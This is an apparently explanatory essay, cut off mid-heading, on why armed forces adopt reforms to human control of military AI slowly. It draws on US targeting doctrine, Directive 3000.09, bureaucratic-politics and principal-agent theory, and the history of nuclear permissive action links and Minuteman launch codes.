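# Why reforms to human control in military AI command systems are adopted slowly

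## How military command procedures are made, and what reformers want to change

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders decide on, authorise and direct military action. It includes a general's headquarters, the radio network that carries orders, the rules on who may approve an airstrike and, increasingly, the software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets. As armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, campaigners, legislators, officers, officials, scientists and companies have proposed rules to keep people in charge of them. In this debate, a reform is a proposal to tighten or secure human control, whether or not it is wise. Several recent changes in the United States, whose rules and disputes are the best documented, have loosened control instead. Armed forces tend to adopt reforms slowly,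 and sometimes adopt the wording without the substance. The reasons are hard to follow without knowing how a strike proceeds and which documents govern it.

### One strike, from detection to assessment

American officers choose and attack targets under joint doctrine, the official guidance on how the US services fight together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) separates deliberate targeting, in which staffs plan attacks on known targets ahead of time, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during operations. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

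Suppose a surveillance drone films a vehicle that might be a mobile missile launcher. In the find step, analysts judge whether the vehicle deserves a closer look. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on it, confirm what and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. They then track it, and if they lose it, they return to the fix step, or even the find step.

The decision to attack is made in the step that doctrine also calls "target". Staff check the proposed attack against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the list of protected sites and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike. In the engage step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive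 and understand it, and checks on the target's identity continue during the attack. Assessment compares the result with the intended effect and may lead to a recommendation to strike again.

People therefore decide at several points, some of them long before any launcher appears. The commander has already set priorities and stated how much risk is tolerable, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise making as many decisions as possible in advance when targets are fleeting. If the expected civilian harm exceeds criteria set for the region, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the President. By contrast, an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps alone, with much less coordination. The same doctrine rules out deciding on a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". That sentence concerns casualty estimates,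 but it would arguably also cover a score that an AI system gives a target.

AI can be used at most of these steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by what they do. During finding and fixing, image-recognition models pick out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in live sensor feeds. Larger platforms merge many sources. MetaConstellation, sold by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and other data and, according to Palantir, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Before the decision, software can nominate targets or rank courses of action. During the engagement, AI may be inside the weapon, for instance to guide it over the last stretch after it has lost contact with its operator.

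### In the loop, on the loop, and what counts as a weapon

A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person initiates or approves the action, as when the officer approves the strike on the launcher. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it, as when a sailor watches a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, ready to shut them off.

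Both phrases describe a person's place in the process, but neither guarantees that the person understands much or has time to think. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that a supervisor on the loop may have only a time-limited veto, and that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which grows under pressure. Her paper is a policy brief that draws on other people's research and reports no trials of its own, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in any particular headquarters.

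The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon with a supervisor on the loop still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile sent against one known column would therefore be semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to look for any tank of a certain type would be autonomous, even if the two missiles looked identical. People in the field still argue about such distinctions, as the title of Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*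 suggests.

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, as Wood and colleagues recount. Early versions followed handwritten decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so a separate program that recommends targets to an officer comes under other rules, even though it can shape a strike as much as the missile does.

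The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set a fixed amount of human involvement. The phrase "human in the loop", common in speeches and news reports, never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington research institute CSIS published before the 2023 revision. Many campaigners and some states want a stricter standard called meaningful human control, which usually requires that a person understand the system, have time to consider and be able to intervene.

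### The layers in which a rule can sit

A reformer who has settled on a rule must still choose where to put it. The options range from an Act of Congress to the settings of a program, and they differ in who controls them and how long a change is likely to last.

| Layer | Who can change it | Whom it binds | Can the public read it? | How easily can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the yearly defence law (the NDAA) | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | The administration and the armed forces | Yes, apart from classified annexes | With difficulty; it takes another statute, unless the provision expires |
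| Presidential memorandum | The President | The departments and agencies it addresses | Often, though parts may be secret | Easily, by a new memorandum |
| Department directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | Every part of the Pentagon, including the services and commands | Often | Fairly easily, once the offices concerned have agreed a text |
| Joint doctrine | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commands, services and joint staffs, with room for exceptions | In part | Slowly as a text; a commander can depart from it in an exceptional case |
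| Rules of engagement | The President, the defence secretary and commanders with delegated authority | The forces in a given operation or region | Seldom in detail | Very easily, by an order |
| Unit training | The services and unit commanders; the chairman for joint standards | Operators and their units | In part | Quickly on paper, slowly in people's habits |
| Software settings | Programme offices, contractors and sometimes users | Everyone who uses that version of the system | Almost never | Often within hours or days, by an update |

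Rules made at the upper layers override those made at the lower ones. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) revoked the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security in a single sentence. It also gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, called for yearly reviews after that, and announced a classified annex. A presidential memorandum cannot change a statute, and this one's closing provisions leave powers granted by law intact. The President's order also did not itself update the directive. The 90 days ended in early September, and by early October no published report of a new version had been found.

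However, rank is a poor guide to influence over a particular strike. A crew at a console works from procedures, drills and a screen, which are what outsiders can see least. The public can read the 2018 targeting doctrine, with its six steps. But the four services' shared procedures for carrying out those steps are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution. A campaigner can learn that somebody must estimate civilian harm before a strike, but not the exact procedure for doing so.

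Software is the most changeable layer. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the institutions behind military automation, cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to modify code, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Parnas attributed the reliability of military software to such repairs. They also meant that a system's behaviour could change in the field while its manuals stayed the same. The Pentagon regulates some software changes. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and requires development teams to record which models they used. The instruction governs how developers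 change code, but does not settle how long a warning should stay on an operator's screen.

### What the proposals would fix, and who presses for them

Proposals about human control, in the narrow sense, concern what a supervisor must be able to see and stop. The Department of Defense already requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show trained operators the state of the system, make clear which actions are theirs and which the machine will perform, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a rule does not change the chain of command, and its burden falls mainly on designers, testers and instructors.

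Authorisation rules set who must approve an action, such as the rule that refers strikes with high expected civilian harm to the defence secretary or the President. Because these rules move power up or down the hierarchy, new leaders have a motive to rewrite them and can often do so quickly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth repealed the previous administration's limits on raids and airstrikes with President Trump's approval, as The Hill reported in *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. He formally approved the change in a meeting with the leaders of US Africa Command. The change loosened control by reducing oversight from Washington and widening the range of people whom American forces may attack.

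Escalation proposals set the time and confirmation required before a larger step. One might require a second, independent source to confirm a missile warning before a command answers with a strike of its own. Ordinary targeting already has a modest rule of this kind. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine, staffs generally do not recommend another attack based on the first damage report, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. At the strategic level, concern about automated escalation goes back at least to the 1980s and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Its designers wanted automation because interception left so little time. Parnas expected the whole battle to last between 30 and 90 minutes. Arms-control specialists feared that, because time was so short, machines would escalate a crisis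 before people could intervene. Any rule that slows the response in such a setting gives up some of the speed the military wanted from the system, which makes escalation rules harder to reconcile with automation than a better display or an off switch.

The groups that press for change have access to different layers. Campaign organisations mostly seek changes to law and treaties, and more transparency about internal rules. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, asked the United States to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent, limit the use of waivers, pass national legislation and work for an international treaty. Legislators can write statutes, but they also use letters and hearings. After the June 2026 memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 would shorten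 testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed six questions, with a reply due by 26 June. One asked how the new text would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. Such a letter cannot change the directive, but it can create a public record of whether and how the Pentagon answered.

Officials and serving officers draft the middle layers, which are directives, doctrine and training standards, and can tighten or loosen a procedure without much public notice. Retired officers can criticise more freely but no longer have the authority to approve changes. Scientists raise technical objections, and a few have resigned over them. Parnas resigned from the missile-defence project's computing panel and published his reasons for thinking that nobody could make the software trustworthy before its first use.

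The companies that make the software can build limits into it or write them into contracts, but the White House has moved against this. In its June memorandum, it told agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or alter an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the order as requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower. It refers to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with White House policy, and it allows temporary waivers.

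### Adoption on paper and adoption in practice

An armed force adopts a reform on paper when the responsible authority issues the rule, and in practice when units have the staff, training, equipment and habits to follow it. The Pentagon's leaders draw much the same distinction when the goal is speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones. In it, Hegseth counted the purchase or delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. He also gave every approval hurdle a responsible owner and a deadline. If an approving office does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. The memo is meant to speed up fielding, but a rule that tightened control could also have an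 owner, a deadline and a required notice when an office fails to respond. Their absence would be an early sign that the rule might not be adopted in practice.

Several military bodies share the work of carrying out a requirement such as one that an operator be able to halt an attack in progress. Under the Department of Defense's division of labour for autonomous weapons, the services design and test the control, write the training and certify the operators. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops joint doctrine. Regional and other combatant commanders must then use the weapon in keeping with its design and its operators' training. These bodies have separate budgets and calendars. A service may install the stop control years before the standard course includes a drill in using it under time pressure. During those years, the directive requires the control and the weapon has it, but units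 have little practice in using it.

Lags of this length do occur. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in July 2025 Hegseth told the chairman to revise the joint minimum training standards for drones, which dated from 2009 and had last been updated in 2011. In those fourteen years, the Pentagon had issued Directive 3000.09 and then revised it. This shows that one layer can stay the same while another changes twice. It does not prove that units neglected the directive, since the training standards dealt with drones in general, and individual services may well have trained to newer standards of their own. The revision was to take the two lightest classes of drone out of the joint standards, which removes a common requirement for them.

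Changes can also fail to spread to higher levels or across the same level. A software update may change what an operator sees before anyone has rewritten the manual, and instructors will go on teaching the old screen. Commanders must follow doctrine unless they judge the circumstances to be exceptional, so a new paragraph of doctrine may have the least effect in the emergencies it was written for. A stricter directive on autonomous weapons would not by itself change how long an officer spends on a target that a decision-support system has recommended. That would require changes to the targeting procedures, the training or the software.

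## What military organisations gain and lose from tighter control

Suppose the Pentagon told its units that a second officer must confirm every target an AI decision-support system recommends. Each service would have to find and train the extra officers. Commanders would wait longer for each strike and could no longer decide alone. The programme office that buys the software would have to pay for a new screen and another round of tests, and would deliver the software later. These burdens would come early, and the people who bear them could measure them. The benefit would be fewer wrong strikes, which would mostly help people outside the service, and nobody could show afterwards which strikes the rule had prevented.

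Officers are also more likely to be blamed for a delay than for skipping a check. If a missile launcher drives off while two officers confer, their superiors can see who caused the delay. When an officer skips the second check, usually nothing goes wrong, because most recommendations would presumably have passed it anyway. The officer will therefore come to see the check as a nuisance, even if it is well worth having over thousands of strikes.

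In their 1972 article *Bureaucratic Politics*, the political scientist Graham Allison and the former Pentagon official Morton Halperin described how such differences shape government policy. They argued that policy usually results from bargaining among officials rather than one person's choice, and that these officials see different sides of a problem largely because they hold different posts. When a new safeguard is proposed, a general may think of readiness, a budget official of cost and a diplomat of allies, and all of them may be sincere. Allison and Halperin also distinguished a decision from the action meant to carry it out. After a president gives an order, a new round of bargaining begins, in which the people who must carry it out can ask for studies, read the text narrowly or put other work first.

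### When it pays to comply

The political scientist Peter Feaver came to this problem through nuclear weapons, tracing the evolution of their coded locks in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), which he edited with Peter Stein. His *Armed Servants* (2003) offers a general theory that treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent. The principals have the right to give orders, but the agent knows more about its own work. Civilians choose how closely to watch officers, who choose whether to do the job as asked, which Feaver calls working, or to follow their own preferences, which he calls shirking. Even a busy officer can shirk by delaying, inflating the estimated cost of an order, or carrying it out in a way that defeats its purpose.

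A simplified condition in the spirit of that theory, much cruder than Feaver's own model, needs only the cost of complying (C), the chance that civilians detect non-compliance (d) and the penalty if they do (P). The organisation complies when

C < d × P

In a hypothetical case, an organisation loses 4 units by complying and 10 if it is caught not complying. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected penalty is 3, which is less than the loss from complying, so the organisation does not comply. At 0.5, the expected penalty is 5, so it loses less by complying. The two losses are equal when the chance of detection is 0.4, which is the loss from complying divided by the penalty.

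A reformer can try to change any of these quantities. Doubling the penalty to 20 would bring compliance even at a detection rate of 0.3, but only if officers believed that civilians would impose it. A president may hesitate to dismiss a popular general during a crisis. Reducing the burden of the control to 2.5 would also bring compliance. Or the control might give the organisation something it wants. If that benefit is worth 2, the net burden of complying falls from 4 to 2, and the organisation complies at the original detection rate and penalty.

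Some failings are usually easier to detect than others. An inspector can easily see whether a weapon has a lock, but will find it much harder to learn whether the crew already knows the combination. If the penalty is the same for both failings, a military organisation loses least by installing the lock and sharing the combination, which means adopting the reform only on paper.

Secrecy makes breaches even less likely to be detected. Classification reduces the number of people who could notice a breach, and it can make it a crime for those who do notice to tell anyone else. If secrecy lowers the chance of detection in the example from 0.5 to 0.3, an organisation that would have complied stops complying, even though its opinion of the rule has not changed. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside campaigners to press for compliance, because a minister can dismiss a complaint made without evidence.

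The condition treats a military service as one person weighing gains and losses, but services contain both officers who want the control and officers who do not. It also leaves out motive. An officer may resist because he believes the control would cause a defeat in war, and any penalty civilians can threaten will seem small by comparison.

### Locks for weapons in allied hands

Commanders of nuclear forces want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a device that stops a weapon from working without an order usually adds something that can fail when the order comes. One such device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. One writer for War on the Rocks says no command system can reconcile the flexibility war requires with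 tight control over nuclear weapons.

The locks on nuclear weapons originated in an inspection tour in late 1960, when members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. US law required the United States to keep possession of warheads intended for allied forces. At a German airfield, the visitors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a young American sentry on the tarmac with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

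Congressman Chet Holifield wrote to President Kennedy in February 1961 for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), calling the custody system "fictional". He also complained that the Department of Defense had failed to give the committee legally required information on the NATO arrangements. Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, to protect against the seizure of a weapon or a revolt by allied colonels. The weapons laboratories soon had prototypes, and from then on officials argued mainly about which weapons should have a lock.

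In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him five options for tighter control of nuclear weapons. The cheapest, at about $3 million, would take until June 1963 and cover the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft held at high alert. The widest, at about $23 million, would take until August 1964 and cover all the nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those of American forces, down to the attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The services stood to lose readiness and discretion. The price of the hardware can hardly explain their resistance, because the money was to come through the budget of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads.

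In September 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that coded locks on nuclear weapons served a useful purpose in certain areas. But he opposed a hurried extension, or perhaps any extension, to weapons that only Americans held. He argued that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops would be left with weapons they could not use. The committee's own findings gave some support to his concern about communications, since its members had discovered at one base that the link to the supreme commander in Paris ran over commercial telephone lines.

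Holifield largely agreed with him. The committee had wanted locks to prevent seizure and sabotage in allied countries, but it thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships would cause needless delay. Generals and congressmen alike accepted a device that limited what a German or Turkish pilot could do, but resisted it when it limited an American captain. Their support depended on whose forces the locks restricted, contrary to a crude reading of Allison and Halperin, on which the watchdog should always want more control.

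Some of the resistance had to do with pride. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) listed two military objections to the locks: resentment at the idea that officers could not be trusted, and fear that the weapons would be less reliable. *When your security is too secure*, a later post on a cryptography mailing list, adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign of distrust. The post is weak evidence of anyone's motives, although it agrees with Bellovin's list. Wiesner had reported general agreement that the simple locks would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, but he conceded that a weapon would be useless if the number to unlock it never arrived.

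He answered that commanders could keep the number at any level of command. They could even release it to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the locks. That flexibility made the order easier to accept, but it also gave anyone who disliked the locks a way to make them ineffective.

### Eight zeros

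Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, believed that he had also secured such locks for Minuteman, the Air Force's main land-based missile, but the records are less clear. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off the decision in August 1963 until they had considered a feasibility report.

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and spent part of that time in an underground bunker, on a crew that controlled ten Minuteman missiles, according to his National Park Service biography. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, had set the launch code to eight zeros. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Blair thought the command worried less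 about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard that might interfere with a wartime order. By his account, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the code decades later.

The Air Force denies that the code for Minuteman missiles was ever eight zeros. The military told the House Armed Services Committee that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on a report in *Foreign Policy*. Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command, a step that an officer interviewed by Air Force Global Strike Command compared to cocking a pistol.

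Blair (2015) replied with documents, including a 1973 revision of the unclassified Minuteman manual that gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. By itself, this is weak evidence that the zeros were the unlock code, because the 1978 manual gives a row of P7s as the normal setting, and crews by then had to dial in a different code when a launch order came. The earlier checklist is better evidence, because it has no step for entering a code. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by taking the enabling code out of them, so the code must have been there. These documents make a strong case that, before 1977, crews needed no number from outside to enable their missiles. The case for the exact digits is weaker, and the Air Force's denial, as reported,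 is about those digits.

Bellovin raised a different objection in a June 2004 email, *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004). He pointed out that a permissive action link sits inside the weapon, while the Minuteman code belonged to the launching equipment. A thief who took the warhead off the missile would not need the launch code. Blair and McNamara had thus used the wrong name for the device. But Bellovin goes too far in adding that the locks had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Wiesner's memo listed several aims a lock might serve, including preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis.

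### Who could have noticed

The Joint Committee was well placed for oversight because its members held clearances, were legally entitled to information, and had seen the weapons for themselves. Even so, Holifield told Lemnitzer that most of Congress wrongly believed the military was following the letter and intent of the law. He felt that the committee was failing its colleagues if it went along. But he also assured the general that the committee had issued no news release about the locks and had handled the whole matter in secret. That secrecy left everyone outside a small circle unable to press for a solution to the problem the committee had found.

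The executive branch had its own reason for keeping quiet. In May 1962 officials told the committee that they would send about 1,000 more warheads to Europe for allied forces before the locks were ready, because the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles to carry them. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), the record of that meeting, shows that they advised against detailed publicity about American custody at least until the locks had made it more effective. There was a respectable argument for withholding the details, since a public account of poorly guarded bombs would have helped anyone planning to steal one, but doing so also postponed outside scrutiny until the danger had passed.

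Secrecy does the most damage when officials apply it selectively, because they can then control what their critics are able to prove. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, who had directed the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gave an example from the debate over nuclear testing. He described the Department of Defense as open to the charge of leaking classified information that suited its case while trying to suppress unclassified findings about fallout.

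Blair knew about the Minuteman codes because he had worked with them, but he still had trouble being heard. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he argued, first in writing to the service and then through intermediaries in Congress, that terrorists might seize a launch centre. Civilian overseers had no comparable first-hand knowledge. The defence secretary who thought he had imposed the control did not know its actual state, so the chance of detection in the compliance condition was close to zero.

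In October 2025 Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to route all communication with Congress through the department's legislative affairs office. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviator, describes the order in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) and takes it as a sign of broken trust between the Pentagon and Congress. An officer who sees a human-control safeguard fail now has one fewer way to tell a legislator, so Congress may find it harder to learn of such failures.

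### What brought the locks in, and when

Presidential attention and a benefit to the military both favoured putting locks on nuclear weapons in Europe. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks top priority that March. The generals also had a use for them, because war plans for West Germany relied on short-range nuclear weapons close to the border, where Soviet troops might overrun them within hours. As Bellovin explains, a locked weapon could be moved forward with much less risk that the enemy, or a desperate junior officer, would fire it. The locks, which began as a restriction, therefore helped commanders place weapons where they wanted them.

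Even so, the work took far longer than Wiesner's two years. Some weapons in Europe had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many of the short-range weapons still had none. That same year, by Bellovin's account, the army and air force of either Greece or Turkey apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons. Fitting the missing locks took about two more years, so the work on the Army's and Air Force's weapons in Europe took roughly fourteen years in all. In 1981, about half of the weapons there still relied on mechanical locks.

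The Air Force first deployed Minuteman in 1962 but did not have a working code for it until 1977. Blair's earlier article suggests that his warnings about terrorists helped bring about the change, and Bellovin also gives them credit. According to the official history that Blair quoted in 2015, however, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer missile crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command proposed letting one of its two members sleep during a shift. That would break the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear controls. To compensate, the command removed the code from the launch centres and had higher authority send it with the launch order.

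The two explanations are compatible, but the second is stronger. Blair and a co-author published their article on nuclear terrorism in 1977, the same year the command replaced the panels, and a service rarely designs, orders and installs new launch equipment within months of reading an article. The savings also explain why an organisation that had tolerated the old arrangement for fifteen years suddenly wanted to end it. In the earlier calculation, they raised the benefit of compliance, while the penalty for non-compliance and the chance of detection hardly changed.

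The Navy resisted coded locks the longest and had the strongest case against them, because foreigners had no custody of its weapons at sea, a submarine is hard to steal, and messages to a submerged boat can fail. It relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and most of the crew. It later added an outside control to its submarines, but the date is uncertain. The year 1997, which would be 35 years after Kennedy's order, comes from a closing subtitle in a feature film about a submarine mutiny. A writer for the Naval Submarine League disputes the film's account of how submarines handle launch orders, so the year is too unreliable to use in calculations.

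### Inertia or opposition

Armed forces are slow to change many things, and a reformer may mistake ordinary slowness for hostility. If general inertia were the whole explanation, changes that threaten nobody's authority would take as long as changes that do. The Army's replacement of its fitness test, which took no power from any general, suggests that they sometimes can. Steckler recounts that the Army began work on a new test in 2013, tried one version, abandoned it after years of trouble and settled on another in June 2025.

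In an August 2026 paper, Steckler explains why the American military struggles to adopt AI. He uses autonomous drones as his case and sorts the obstacles into eight groups. He was not writing about why the military struggles to restrain AI, so the last column below is an inference from his examples to the reforms discussed here.

| Bottleneck | An example from Steckler's paper | Does it also slow a rule that tightens human control? |
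|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection software performs roughly 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | Sometimes, for instance if an off switch must work over a jammed radio link |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, long after units had lost faith in the idea | Yes, though the same habit can protect a control once crews are used to it |
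| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a 2023 plan for thousands of drones within two years, had delivered only hundreds by August 2025 | Yes, since several offices must agree on the text |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Yes, but Congress can also force a control through |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on cheap Chinese parts | Hardly |
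| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter first flew a year after its contract and needed six more years to gain clearance for operations | Partly, because somebody must test the control too |
| Integration | During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain postponed an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat | Yes, since crews need training and doctrine |
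| Oversight constraints | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | No; human approval is what the reform sets out to protect |

Most of these obstacles would delay a safeguard as easily as they would delay a drone. The exception is oversight, which Steckler counts as a bottleneck and campaigners call human control. He recommends modernising testing and oversight, not abolishing them, partly because soldiers will refuse tools they do not trust, like the captain who postponed the update. A well-tested control could therefore help the military adopt the system it restrains, much as locks helped the military deploy nuclear weapons forward.

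Steckler based the paper on his own service and on interviews, and he did not set out to separate inertia from opposition, but one of his stories is relevant to the incentives. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the Apache-Shadow pairing. The Army was still publishing praise of the pairing in 2024, months after it had announced the end of the programme. Officers who reported success did well, while junior leaders had no reliable way to pass their doubts upwards, so the failing project continued for years. The same reporting habits would also hide the failure of a safeguard.

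The nuclear locks allow a closer comparison because the device was the same and only the owner of the weapon differed. The Joint Chiefs accepted the locks for allied-held weapons but objected to them for their own, which is selective opposition. Yet the work in Europe took nearly as long to finish as the work on Minuteman, despite having the highest national priority, which looks like inertia. However, Europe had some working locks within months of the order, while Minuteman, if Blair is right, had no effective locks for fifteen years. Inertia can explain a slow rollout, but it hardly explains a checklist instruction for crews to keep the lock open.

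Changes that give commanders more power can also be adopted quickly. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. Maven took no decision away from commanders. But it was also software, which is easier to spread than aircraft, so its quick adoption does not prove that officers' preferences determine which changes are adopted. Replicator also counts against that explanation, because it fell far short even though the deputy defence secretary promoted it herself.

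### Announcements and completed changes

Pentagon leaders have spent 2026 trying to overcome the same inertia. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and, in passages quoted by Steckler, for "re-imagining" how the military operates instead of adding AI to existing routines. Such a document can set priorities immediately, but whether a battalion works differently depends on the eight bottlenecks. Seven months later, Steckler found mostly narrow tools that help people process data.

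The counter-drone guidance of November 2026 reaches further into daily routine. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. In terms of the compliance condition, Hegseth has raised the chance of detecting a refusal. Superiors will read a record of any official who refuses a request or asks for another week, but as far as the report shows, there is no equivalent record when an official approves one too quickly. The guidance may be sensible where drones threaten a base, but it loosens control by exposing officials to scrutiny for caution and not for haste.

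The guidance also shows how hurried rules can need early correction. Within days, Hegseth issued a corrected version that removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal support, along with a line on coordinating reviews of new weapons with that lawyer's help. Legal review remains in place, but completed reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which exists to speed up the weapons. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change.

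Hegseth's most ambitious change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the internal timetable that the project's leaders issued two months later. They gave themselves until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics, until the end of the year to consult Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. The command is due to reach initial operational capability, when it can begin its basic work, by 1 October 2027.

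This is very fast compared with the fitness test. But in early December 2026 there was only an approved mission, a planning team and a list of dates. A new unified combatant command must be authorised by statute, and the services that must give up people and money to it have the same reasons to delay as the services that once had to accept coded locks.

The difference is what the leadership has done to prevent delay. McNamara had no one in the launch bunkers to tell him that his locks were open, whereas this project's two leaders report directly to Hegseth. Their memo also plans for Congress not passing the legislation, in which case the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

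## How units absorb, or fail to absorb, lessons about automation

An armed force may want to correct a failure and still repeat it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. No service had anything to gain from these shootdowns, so the conflict of interest that delayed the nuclear locks was largely absent. Investigators in both countries worked out most of what happened, and the general who ran the Army's air-defence centre asked for help preventing more such deaths. Fourteen years later, the psychologist who led that work wrote that crews were still making similar mistakes in tests.

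### Two theories of learning

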